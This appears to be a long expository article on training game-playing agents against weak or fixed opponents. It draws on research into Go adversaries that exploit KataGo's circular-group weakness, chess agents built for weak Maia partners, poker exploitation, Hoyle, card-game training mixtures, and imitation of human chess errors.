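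Wu adds that training does little to steer the adversary towards robust plans. One way of setting up the circle might leave an ordinary opponent few chances to spoil it by accident, while another might leave many chances that this particular network never takes. Training against that network alone favours the second plan if it works slightly more often. This would help to explain why the adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two Go programs it had not trained against. According to Wu, such programs sometimes find the refutation by chance, occasionally without having detected any danger.

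Wang and colleagues counted such errors in 50 games against KataGo searching a million positions per move, more than any victim had used in training. The adversary lost nine games. In five of those, it reached a position it could have won with best play but then let the trapped group escape. The immediate cause was that the adversary's search modelled KataGo as playing without search. When they gave the modelled KataGo some search, the adversary found the right move in all five positions. In two of them, ten simulated positions per move were enough. This fits Wu's explanation, since a move that is safe against the modelled opponent can lose to the real one, but five positions can't show how much of the carelessness came from training.

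Wu has also described a way to train on weak play with less risk of this kind. In some of KataGo's self-play games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and the network receives this difference as an input when playing either side. The stronger side learns to prefer positions where the weaker one is likely to make a mistake. Because of the input, the network can learn that the trap is worth 0.7 in one kind of game and 0 in another.

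### Chess agents built for weaker partners

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured what a strong chess system gives up when it adapts to weak players. The strong system was a small version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, with an estimated rating of about 3050. The weak player was Maia, a human-like network trained in this case on the games of people rated around 1100, near the bottom fifth of players on Lichess.

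The experiments used two games in which a strong and a weak player share a side. In *tag team*, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it, and the two may not consult. In *hand and brain*, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move with a piece of that type. The weak player on each side is a Maia, so a strong player must allow for a weak partner and can also take advantage of a weak opponent.

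Hamade and colleagues built three agents for these games. The *tree* agent is Maia with a search added, so that it plans as if everyone played like Maia. The *expector* agent simulates the next few moves using models of the other players and picks the move with the best expected result. The *attuned* agent, the only one of the three that learns from play, is a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

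| Agent | Tag team, against Leela and Maia | Hand and brain, against Leela and Maia | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |

The percentages are shares of the points, with 50% meaning equal strength. Every agent did better than Leela with the weak players involved and much worse without them. Weakness alone can't explain the gains, because Maia itself scored only 7.5% as the senior partner in the tag-team game.

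By Leela's evaluation, the expector agent's average move gave up 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, against 1.16 for the Leela on the other team. But the expector's Maia gave up only 3.37 points per move, against 4.21 for the opposing Maia, so the expector's team lost 0.21 points per move in one comparison and gained 0.84 in the other. Part of this gain came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. When Hamade and colleagues restricted the agent to looking one move ahead, so that it could only try to trick the opposing Maia, it still scored 62.5%. A version that tried only to help its own partner scored 57.0%.

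Moves that exploit one level of weakness can fail against another. When a Maia trained on players rated 1900 replaced the 1100 version as the weak player on both teams in the tag-team game, the expector designed for the 1100 version dropped from 66.5% to 53.0%, and the tree agent dropped from 56.5% to 41.5%. Agents designed for the 1900 version stayed above 50% in both games when the 1100 version was the weak player. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents designed for weaker players take more risks to exploit them, and that these risks backfire when a better player doesn't make the expected mistake. In the first calculation, this is the case where $q$ is below 0.5.

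The losses in ordinary chess are harder to interpret. The tree agent is built on Maia, so it never had Leela's strength. The expector searches less than Leela does and still allows for weak players who are no longer in the game. The attuned agent did begin as Leela, but its training changed it in two ways. The results of the mixed games changed its value estimates, because a position that only exact play can win is worth less to a team whose next move may be Maia's. Its policy also trained by imitating moves that Maia had played.

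Hamade and colleagues partly separated the effects of imitation and value learning by training another version for the tag-team game without Maia's moves as targets. They used 40,000 games to make up for the lost data. This version scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, compared with 12.5% for the original, so imitation seems to account for much of the damage. The rest could come from value estimates suited to the wrong game, or from further training on a fairly small set of games. Training a copy of Leela further on the same number of ordinary chess games would help distinguish these explanations. The version without Maia's moves also did slightly worse in the tag-team game, scoring 52%. Hamade and colleagues suspect that some knowledge of Maia's moves had made the original version's search more realistic.

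Later studies have used Maia as a partner for other purposes. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) pairs Leela with a Maia rated 1900 against Stockfish, and *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) gives human players a Maia rated 1500 as a teammate. Both use a Maia of fixed strength, and neither measures how much training with a weak player weakens a strong system's play in ordinary chess.

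### Would more training fix it?

A natural objection is that these learners are just undertrained, and that the adversary would stop playing Go like a beginner if it trained on enough games.

The objection has some force for the careless move, because the careful move scores 0.02 higher and a learner that plays long enough will find this out. But more training makes things worse for the trap, which scores 0.7 against the sound move's 0.5, so additional games give the learner better evidence for the unsound choice. About 20 tries are enough to establish the difference at two standard errors. With unlimited games and no estimation error, the learner would set the trap every time.

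Game theory has standard measures for this. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a paper on poker, defines the *best-response gain* as the most a player could win from a particular opponent beyond what equilibrium play guarantees. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much a perfectly prepared opponent could win from it beyond that opponent's guaranteed result. In the trap position, sound play guarantees 0.5, so the gain from the trap is 0.2 and its exploitability is 0.5. A perfect best response collects the whole gain, but *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) warns that players other than its target may exploit it.

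Undertraining is also an unlikely explanation for the Go adversary's weak general play, given how much compute it used. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo needed 513 days of processing on one graphics chip to overtake two earlier superhuman programs by self-play. The circular-group adversary used 2,223 such days and reached the level of a beginner. Some of that processing ran the victim's compute-heavy searches, so the adversary did not get four times as much training as KataGo. But it was winning nearly all its games against its training opponent, so it had little to gain there from learning to play well in general.

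Changing the opponent does help. The *restricted Nash response*, a method from poker research, prepares the learner for an opponent who plays the known weak strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible against the learner. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) states the method formally. In the trap position, the trap now scores $0.7p$, because the opponent never falls for it when playing well. The learner returns to the sound move once $p$ is below about 0.71.

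A much smaller share of strong opponents is enough to correct the careless move. If one opponent in twenty is strong and always finds the refutation, the overall refutation rate rises from 2% to 6.9%, and the number of visits needed to detect the mistake falls from about 200 to 54. With the same share of strong opponents, the trap would still score 0.665, so the learner would keep playing it. A few games against a strong player can therefore correct careless moves that gain the learner nothing, but unsound moves that gain a lot persist until strong opponents are common.

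Poker experiments suggest that this trade-off is often favorable. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) reports that earlier researchers typically set $p$ to 0.95 or 0.99 and kept most of the winnings of a full best response with much lower exploitability. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate version in Leduc Hold'em, a very small form of poker. With $p$ at 0.5, the exploitability can in theory be as large as the gain, but it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. Against opponents who were already close to optimal, however, the exploitability could exceed the gain.

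The poker system *AlphaExploitem* trains against weak hand-written policies as well as a league and past versions of itself. It is the clearest case of a learner that exploits weak opponents without becoming unsound. In Leduc Hold'em, it won most from the most exploitable of them, such as players who bet wildly. By the end of training, it nearly broke even against an equilibrium policy, as did a comparison system trained without the weak policies.

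## Which positions the opponent lets the learner see

A strong opponent can correct the learner's careless moves only in positions their games reach. Positions that never come up in training supply no results and no training targets, so the learner's play there depends on what it has learned from other positions. Even an opponent that punishes every mistake can leave gaps in the learner's play if their games always follow the same few lines of play.

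### How both players decide what comes up

If only one sequence of moves leads to position $s$, the probability that a game reaches it is

$$\rho^{\mu,\nu}(s)=\prod_i\mu(a_i\mid s_i)\,\prod_i\nu(b_i\mid s'_i)$$

where the first product covers the learner's moves on the way to $s$ and the second covers the opponent's. When several move orders lead to the same position, their probabilities add up. Dividing by the average number of positions in a game gives shares that sum to one, leaving aside positions that repeat within a game. These shares are the distribution of visited positions, $d^{\mu,\nu}(s)$.

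A position is rare if either player seldom makes a move that leads to it. Suppose the learner offers a certain pawn sacrifice in 10% of its games and the opponent accepts it 2% of the time. The accepted sacrifice then comes up 2,000 times in a million games. If a few early losses lead the learner to offer it in only 0.1% of games, that number falls to 20. The losses may have been bad luck, but the learner now plays far fewer of the games that could show this.

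When a learner overrates a position, it therefore heads for it, does worse than expected and lowers its estimate. But it stays away from positions it underrates, so those estimates remain too low. An opponent can change this by forcing the learner into those positions.

Training reduces an average of the network's errors, and the visited positions supply the weights:

$$\sum_s d^{\mu,\nu}(s)\,\ell_\theta(s)$$

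Here $\ell_\theta(s)$ is the loss in position $s$, such as the loss AlphaZero uses. A network of limited size reduces this sum most by getting the common positions right, even if it does worse on rare ones. If a weakened opponent usually loses its queen by move 15, most of the training positions are easy wins, and level rook endings contribute almost nothing to the sum.

The learner's play in positions it never visited depends on how it stores what it has learned. A lookup table has a separate entry for every position, so the entry for an unvisited position keeps its starting value throughout training. A neural network uses the same parameters for all positions, so every update also changes its output in positions it has not seen. It may evaluate a new pawn structure well, because open files and exposed kings matter there too, but it may also evaluate it badly, and no result from training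 will reveal the mistake. AlphaZero's search examines many positions that never arise on the board, but the update trains the network only on positions from the game itself.

### Hoyle and the fork it kept missing

Epstein (1993) argued in *Learning in the Right Places* that a learner can get most of what it needs from a small number of positions. Her evidence came from Hoyle, a program that starts with general knowledge about board games and the rules of a particular game, then improves by playing. Hoyle analyses its games to extract specific pieces of knowledge, and is not a neural network. It learned to play 18 games as well as human experts.

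Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions. In several games of about this size, people often become expert after seeing at most 7% of the positions, which would be about 380 here. Epstein called the positions that matter most *key nodes*. They are the smallest set of positions that a learner can visit, then stop learning, and still play expertly everywhere. The set depends on the learner and its prior knowledge, since another learner may already know how to handle some of these positions.

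One of Hoyle's key nodes in tic-tac-toe arises when X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre and O is to move. O must play on an edge. If O takes a corner instead, X takes the last corner, which blocks O's line and creates a fork, two threats at once. Hoyle always chose the corner in this position unless it had encountered the position in training. After encountering it once against an expert, Hoyle had everything it still needed to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

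Epstein (1993), in *Toward a Theory for Well-Guided Search*, notes that a learner can reach such a position by chance, through its own choice of moves or because the opponent drives it there. A perfect opponent need not drive the learner there, because it has other moves that also lead to a draw. A random opponent playing X opens in a corner with probability 4/9 and later picks the opposite corner with probability 1/7, so the position arises in about one game in sixteen if O always answers in the centre.

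But a random player seldom punishes the mistake. After O takes the corner, the random player finds the necessary reply one time in five and then completes its remaining line one time in three, so the mistake loses one game in fifteen. If a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, and O plays sensibly afterwards, the corner move averages 0.90 and the correct edge move 0.97. Against perfect play, they score 0 and 0.5. A learner that relied on average results would need to try each move about 80 times against the random player before the difference reached two standard errors. Against a perfect player that always led the game to this position, it could learn from one game that the corner move loses.

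Hoyle also learned *lose tic-tac-toe*, in which completing a line loses the game. X's correct first move is the centre, but Hoyle and most newcomers rate it as terrible. If Hoyle tries it as X, it will probably lose anyway because it has not yet learned how to continue, and the loss can make it less likely to try the move again. If an expert opens in the centre against Hoyle, Hoyle learns the move and uses it in later games. A strong opponent helps here by showing the value of a move that Hoyle would have continued to underrate from its own play.

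In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Epstein had Hoyle learn three small board games against trainers whose error rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and also by playing itself. Hoyle then played four test opponents of different strengths. Epstein measured *reliability*, the share of games in which Hoyle got at least the result an expert would, and *power*, its ability to win when the opponent gave it the chance. A player can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. One that draws every game of tic-tac-toe is perfectly reliable but has no power, while one that sets unsound traps may beat weak opponents often and lose to strong ones.

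At tic-tac-toe, only the trainer with a 10% error rate produced a version of Hoyle that passed Epstein's test. After self-training, Hoyle lost 30% of its games against perfect play, all of which it could have drawn. This fits the missed-fork explanation, since a program that does not recognize the danger to O has no particular reason to set up the position when it plays X.

Epstein found that a trainer's errors broaden the learner's experience but also set a bad example. The bad example was partly due to Hoyle's design, because one of its components deliberately imitated the trainer. Hoyle's poor results with very weak trainers therefore reflect both the mistakes it copied and the mistakes the trainer failed to punish, so they do not isolate the effect of the positions it saw. The comparison between the trainers with 0% and 10% error is more informative. Imitation would have favoured the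 perfect trainer, yet Hoyle did better with the one that sometimes erred, most likely because it saw more varied positions.

Epstein also alternated lessons, in which Hoyle played against a strong player, with practice games that Hoyle played against itself, and this mixture worked particularly well. The lessons brought Hoyle into the important parts of the game, and practice let it explore nearby positions that the expert would have avoided. The 10% figure is unlikely to apply to chess, where games are much longer and one error by a strong player can decide the result.

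### Fixed opponents, self-play and mixtures

Later experiments compare whole training schemes, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of positions. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player card game whose players race to get rid of their cards. One group played against the current version of itself, another against earlier versions saved during the same run, and a third only against Smart, a rule-based player that always makes the same choice in a given situation. Every agent trained for 320,000 games and then played 1,000 test games against each of three types of opponent. With four players, an even score is winning 25% of games.

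| Learning method | Training opponents | Wins against random players | Wins against greedy players | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Policy gradient | Earlier selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Policy gradient | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Value learning | Current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Value learning | Earlier selves | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
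| Value learning | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Self-play gave the best result in every column, including the one for Smart. This seems odd, because training against Smart should produce the best response to Smart. Patwa suggests that Smart keeps steering the game into the same narrow part of the tree, so the learner sees too few situations and tries too few moves. Patwa also credits self-play's built-in curriculum, which keeps exposing the learner's remaining mistakes.

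Some of the gap may simply come from the amount of training data. In self-play the learner played all four seats and trained on the decisions from each. Against Smart it played one seat, so each game supplied roughly a quarter as many training examples. Repeating the Smart experiment with four times as many games would show how much of the gap comes from the opponent. Each figure also comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

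The learner's own randomness mattered about as much as its opponents did. When Patwa added a moderate reward for keeping several moves in play, the self-play policy-gradient agent's score against Smart rose from 37.1% to 43.5%. With a larger reward, it scored 39.7%. Patwa links the improvement to exploration and to the agent being harder to predict. Exploration would help because a learner that stops trying a move also stops visiting the positions that follow it.

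An older experiment with far more training had the opposite result against the training opponent. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots for 100 million steps. An agent trained only against the organizers' standard opponent beat it by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1. An agent trained against a changing pool of the standard opponent and saved versions of learning agents beat the standard opponent by only 6.1 to 0.2. But when the two agents played each other, the one trained only against the standard opponent lost 0.7 to 14.3.

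With enough training, a fixed opponent can produce the better specialist, as the theory predicts. Patwa's agents may have stopped training well before that point. The air hockey result also shows that an agent can beat one opponent by a large margin and have almost no ability against another. Orsula had hoped that training on sequences generated by a learned model of the game would prepare the specialist for unfamiliar play, but it did not. The model had learned only from games against one opponent, so its sequences did not replace experience against other players.

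In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) call the problem with a weak fixed opponent an "opponent bottleneck". Their agents for Gin Rummy, a two-player card game, could beat random play in more than 99% of games, so they soon had little left to learn from it. The researchers built a strong rule-based expert for testing and left it out of the training games, but they used it to choose which saved version of an agent to keep.

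The best training schedule started with random opponents, moved to a growing pool of the agent's past versions, and finally added games against its current self. Training against a pool of past versions with no schedule broke down after about ten million steps. The final agent won 34.2% of its games against the expert, compared with about 30% for an earlier self-play champion. That gain came from several changes made together, including a more cautious update rule and a different reward, so the comparison does not show how much the schedule contributed.

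The expert still won about two games in three. Kelidari and colleagues tried larger networks and showed the learner its opponent's hidden cards, but neither change closed the gap. Positions missing from the learner's training remain a possible cause. The expert took no part in training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether practice against such a player would have helped.

Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, changed the mixture of opponents more directly. Agents played 1.25 million training games of Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden cards and a lot of luck. Their opponents came from a pool of fixed players and a growing number of the agents' own past versions. In one recipe, past versions could gradually replace the fixed players. In the other, called A-plus, fixed players were chosen at least 40% of the time. By the end of training, A-plus agents were playing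 almost 60% of their games against fixed players.

Ananda Kumar then tested the agents against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. The language models scored 7.3% against A-plus and 14.8% against the recipe without the 40% rule. A-plus also won more often against the random player (93.9% compared with 89.7%) and the rule-based program (97.3% compared with 95.4%). In a playoff among 20 trained agents, however, the three from A-plus finished 16th, 17th and 20th. Their average rank was 17.7, compared with 14.0 for the agents from the other recipe.

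Ananda Kumar's explanation is that agents that mostly play their past selves learn to beat opponents that play as they do, while agents that keep meeting different players learn to handle unfamiliar play. The language models are the best test of this, because the random player and the rule-based program had been in the training pool. But both language models are weak at the game, and one only broke even against random play. The results therefore can't distinguish skill against unfamiliar opponents from skill at beating weak ones, which A-plus had practised more. Testing against a strong opponent from outside the pool would separate the two.

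There is also little sign that an agent has to choose between the two abilities. The playoff champion came from another recipe, in which about 30% of late games were against fixed opponents. The champion scored 92.2% against the language models, compared with 92.5% to 92.8% for the A-plus agents, a difference well within the margin of error. The headline comparison is also between just two training runs, since the three A-plus agents were saved versions from one run and the five agents from the recipe without the rule were saved versions from another.

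### When a weak opponent's positions help

A weak opponent can expose a learner to a wider range of positions by making moves that a strong one would avoid. In chess, a strange opening may lead to positions with an exposed king in the middle of the board or an unusual set of pieces. A system that will later face ordinary people needs to play such positions well, but it may see few of them if it trains only against excellent players.

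A weakened opponent can also narrow the range of positions the learner sees. If the opponent loses early, the learner seldom reaches difficult endings. If it always makes the same kind of mistake, the learner will tend to steer towards that mistake, and the positions they reach will become more alike as the learner improves. Variety alone isn't enough, though. The random tic-tac-toe player regularly brings about the important position, but then plays too badly for the results to show clearly which move is correct.

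A weak opponent therefore helps most when it creates the position and something stronger chooses the replies. In chess, an engineer could let a weak player make the first 15 moves and then have a strong player take over its side. The learner would see the unusual positions that weak play produces without learning from the weak player's failure to exploit them.

Ananda Kumar used a related method before the main training began. In four of the five recipes, the agent first learned to imitate several teachers, using positions from 500 games that the teachers had played against one another. The agent was weaker than the teachers and made mistakes they would not have made, so it reached positions missing from those games. Using a procedure called DAgger, Ananda Kumar then had the agent play another 500 games and recorded, as training targets, what each teacher would have done in the positions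 the agent reached.

Training a learner on positions it reaches itself works only if the teacher's answers are good enough and the learner can use them. Kelidari and colleagues tried a similar procedure with a language model as the teacher. Although the student reached its own positions during training and learned to reproduce the teacher's moves almost exactly on the training data, it won almost no games. They suggest that the student may have picked up misleading clues to the teacher's choices, or may have been too small to represent the reasoning behind them.

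### Defending Go programs against the missing positions

KataGo's trouble with circular groups looks like a gap that self-play could leave. The adversary that exploits it is a weak player overall, so ordinary self-play might seldom produce the positions it aims for. If missing positions were the whole problem, adding them to the training should fix it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

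KataGo's developer had already begun the simplest defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions containing circular groups. Both sides then played strongly, so a move that lost the group would usually have lost the game. The resulting versions of KataGo defended well against the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. One used a slightly different and larger circular shape and beat a May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another led an earlier version to give away two stones for no benefit, a trick unrelated to circles. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, and training it took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

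For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games when it searched enough, and it still beat the older ones after later rounds. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to training data large enough to include games from every round.

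The final version of KataGo remained beatable by new adversaries. The last adversary in the series won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, which had never trained against the intermediate versions, won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions, after using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder and more computationally demanding, but did not remove the weakness.

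Missing positions alone do not easily explain these results. By the final round, KataGo had seen many circular groups, and training strongly rewarded saving them because losing one usually meant losing the game. The new attacks differed in the group's size and location, and in the stones inside it. These differences are minor to people, who find the defence about equally easy in each case. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had seen but did not reliably handle the others. A few examples of a missing position may therefore help a network less than they would help a human player who grasps the general idea.

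The third defence replaced the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for very large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from self-play and, with enough search, reached the level of top human players.

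The new program had the same flaw. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program examined 512. That score is low, but it is striking for a player that loses to amateurs, and it suggests that the two kinds of network had learned a similar error.

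Since the convolutional design can't be the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of evaluating positions may gain little from exploring unusual plans. Both sides can then share a flaw in how they judge a group, like the blind spot about the undefended rook. Their experiment doesn't establish that self-play is the cause, because the two kinds of program also share other features, and the cause could lie in how neural networks generalize. A much larger transformer might also behave differently.

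A better test would change the opponents while keeping the network the same. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training methods that maintain a population of different strategies, or search directly for an equilibrium, might find and remove such flaws. If a Go program trained with one of these methods still lost to newly trained circular attacks, self-play would be less likely to be the cause. If it resisted them, the case for more varied opponents would be much stronger.

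## When the weakness is copied

A learner can misjudge moves or miss important positions even if no update pushes it towards its opponent's play. It can copy the opponent only if the argument's first premise, that training updates the learner on its own moves and the results of its games, is false. This is obvious when an engineer uses another player's moves as training targets. It is less obvious when a handicap makes the learner play moves it would not have chosen and the update treats them as its own.

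### Maia, a network trained to make human mistakes

Maia, the human-like network that Hamade and colleagues used as a weak partner, is designed to copy weak players. Its developers took the AlphaZero framework and replaced self-play with human games. *Introducing Maia* (Maia Chess, 2020) explains that the network is given a position from a real game and trained to predict the move the person made. The developers sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each.

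The developers measured *move-matching accuracy*, which is how often a network's most probable move is the one the person played. It ranged from 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, to just over 52%. Each network's accuracy peaked at a different rating. Limiting an engine's search makes it weaker, but doesn't give it a weak human's errors. The developers also tested versions of Stockfish that could look only a few moves ahead, and these matched human moves about 35–40% of the time. Even the version that looked one move ahead predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones.

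Weak players' blunders are partly predictable, so they are not just random errors mixed in with good moves. When people made a terrible move, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicted that exact move about a quarter of the time. In one position, the networks for players rated 1100 to 1400 all choose a tempting pawn push that attacks the queen but loses most of White's advantage, while the networks for 1500 and above choose a pawn capture that keeps it.

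Later versions use one network that receives the players' ratings as an input, and Maia Chess now offers one that can target any rating from 600 to 2600. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, Maia-3, which was trained on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. On a common test set of 884,049 positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original networks. Part of the gain comes from giving the network the seven previous positions as well as the current one. *Matilda* (2026), which builds on Maia-3, calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves.

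### Four levels of player, one level of program

Training on weak players' games doesn't always produce a weak player. Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010), in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, wanted chess programs that played at four amateur levels. They started with a simple program that searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches, using a weighted sum of 332 features such as the value of each type of piece and of the squares it stands on. They fitted a separate set of weights to the games of players rated about 1000, 1200, 1400 and 1600, so that the moves those players chose would tend to score higher than the alternatives.

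A player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97% of the points. The 1600 version scored 63.5% against the 1000 version when both looked two half-moves ahead, and 53% when both looked four half-moves ahead. In blitz games on an internet server, the four versions had ratings between 1088 and 1143 when they looked one half-move ahead, and between 1839 and 1898 when they searched as far as time allowed. Deeper search raised their ratings by about 750 points, while the choice of training games changed them by no more than 60.

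This is probably because most of a beginner's bad moves are oversights. The beginner doesn't notice that a piece is under attack, but the program's search includes the capture anyway. The weights can't store that kind of oversight, though they can store a preference, such as overvaluing knights.

Some poor judgement did pass into the program's play. All four versions valued the queen at only a little over five pawns, rather than the usual nine. All four also lost to the program with its original hand-set weights, which took between 62% and 78% of the points at a search depth of four half-moves. Paulsen and Fürnkranz guess that the queen's low value reflects how often weak players blunder after winning a queen. But their method learned from the moves people chose, not from game results, so that explanation is hard to accept without some further step.

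### How averaging removes errors

A network can outplay the people it imitates even without search. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue the written record of a chess game, using only Lichess games by players rated below a set limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it imitated.

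The improvement depended on a low *temperature*, 0.001. Temperature controls how strongly a program favours its most probable move. At temperature 1, the program draws its moves with the probabilities it learned. As the temperature approaches 0, it nearly always plays the most probable move.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a certain position and the other 60% spread evenly over six different mistakes. A perfect imitator learns a probability of 0.4 for the best move and 0.1 for each mistake. At temperature 1 it plays the best move 40% of the time, just as the players do. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives

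$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+6\times0.1^2}=0.73$$

Near temperature 0, the system plays the best move every time. This is in effect a vote among the players, in which the best move gets more votes than any other even though most players missed it.

These small improvements add up over a game. A player who finds the right move nine times out of ten gets through 20 critical positions without a mistake in only 12% of games. If the right move is the most common choice in each position, the network at low temperature gets through all 20 every time.

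No such gain is possible at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at that temperature gets the average of its sources' scores, which can't exceed the best source's score. The proof assumes that every source is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position.

Voting removes errors only if people make different ones. Suppose 50% of players fall for the same tempting mistake and 40% find the best move. At low temperature, the network plays the mistake every time, so it plays this position worse than the people it learned from, half of whom avoided the mistake. Maia's record with terrible blunders suggests how common this is. In about a quarter of cases, the blunder was also the network's most probable move, so a vote would have kept it. Averaging still helps overall. According to the Maia Chess software notes, the original networks play above their target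 ratings because they choose the average player's move.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in 100 games that the 1000-limit network played against Stockfish's lowest level. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning after a move rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points, with the largest gains in a small number of positions, as would be expected if low temperature mostly removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500-limit network failed to improve because stronger players' moves are less varied. Variety did fall as the rating limit rose, but they could measure it only in positions that occur often, and three networks are too few to show whether it explains the result.

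Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the effect of independent errors more directly, using invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had their own wrong beliefs about the rest, then trained a small language model on the experts' statements. At temperature 0 the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because about 20 experts agreed on each true answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At temperature 1 its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

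Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share misconceptions. They argue that a model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know, because the better-informed answers then outnumber the others. This helps less in chess, because players can avoid some kinds of position but must move in every position that arises, including those they don't understand.

### What an imitator knows but doesn't play

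A network that plays a weak move may still contain the information needed for a better one. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher settings. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and this hardly changed with the rating setting.

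Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's final layer, separately for each concept, to output the best move. At settings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% in positions outside the retraining data. The low setting therefore seems to change how Maia-2 uses the concepts it detects more than which ones it detects.

This finding may not extend to a network trained only on beginners' games, which might have much less to recover. Maia-2 also trained on the games of strong players, and Jiao and colleagues chose positions that it already handled well at high settings.

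### Predicting the opponent's moves without playing them

Predicting an opponent's moves need not make a network play them. The networks that Hernandez and colleagues trained to do this in Connect4 had a separate output, or *head*, for the predictions, beside those for the policy and the value. The training loss was

$$\ell=\lambda(\ell_v+\ell_\pi)+\ell_o,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell_o}}$$

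Here $\ell_v$ is the error in the value, $\ell_\pi$ measures how far the policy is from the learner's own search probabilities, and $\ell_o$ is the error in predicting the opponent's moves. As these predictions improve, $\lambda$ gives more weight to the learner's own targets. If $\ell_o$ falls from 1 to 0.25, $\lambda$ doubles.

If the opponent blunders, the term $\ell_o$ makes the prediction head more likely to predict that blunder, but the blunder never becomes a target for the policy head.

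The predictions affect the learner's play through the search, which examines the opponent's likely replies first but can override the predictions. Hernandez and colleagues did not force the simulated opponent to follow the predicted moves because they expected this to produce brittle play, especially where the predictions were wrong.

Training the prediction head on the full set of probabilities from which the opponent drew its move gave more accurate predictions than training it on only the move played. But win rates did not detectably differ when the search used these predictions. Each comparison had only six runs with each kind of target, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

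Using one output for both jobs removes this separation, as it did in the attuned agent that Hamade and colleagues trained on Maia's moves. Hoyle had a similar problem because the component that imitated its trainer also helped choose Hoyle's moves.

### When the learner itself is handicapped

Engineers often make a learner play some random moves during training so that it tries moves it would otherwise ignore. A learner trained with a policy gradient can copy this randomness.

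Suppose the opponent is so weak that either of two moves always wins, and the learner's network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the learner draws its own moves, the first move's score rises by 0.1 nine times in ten and falls by 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it doesn't change. Now suppose a coin flip replaces the learner's choice, but the update still treats the move as the learner's own. The score then rises by 0.1 half the time and falls by 0.9 the other half, an average change of −0.4. The score keeps falling on average until both moves have a probability of 0.5, at which point the learner has copied the coin flip.

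In this example, subtracting the average result of 1 makes every update zero and stops the drift. A more general remedy is to leave the forced moves out of the policy update, or to reweight them to account for how often the learner would have chosen them.

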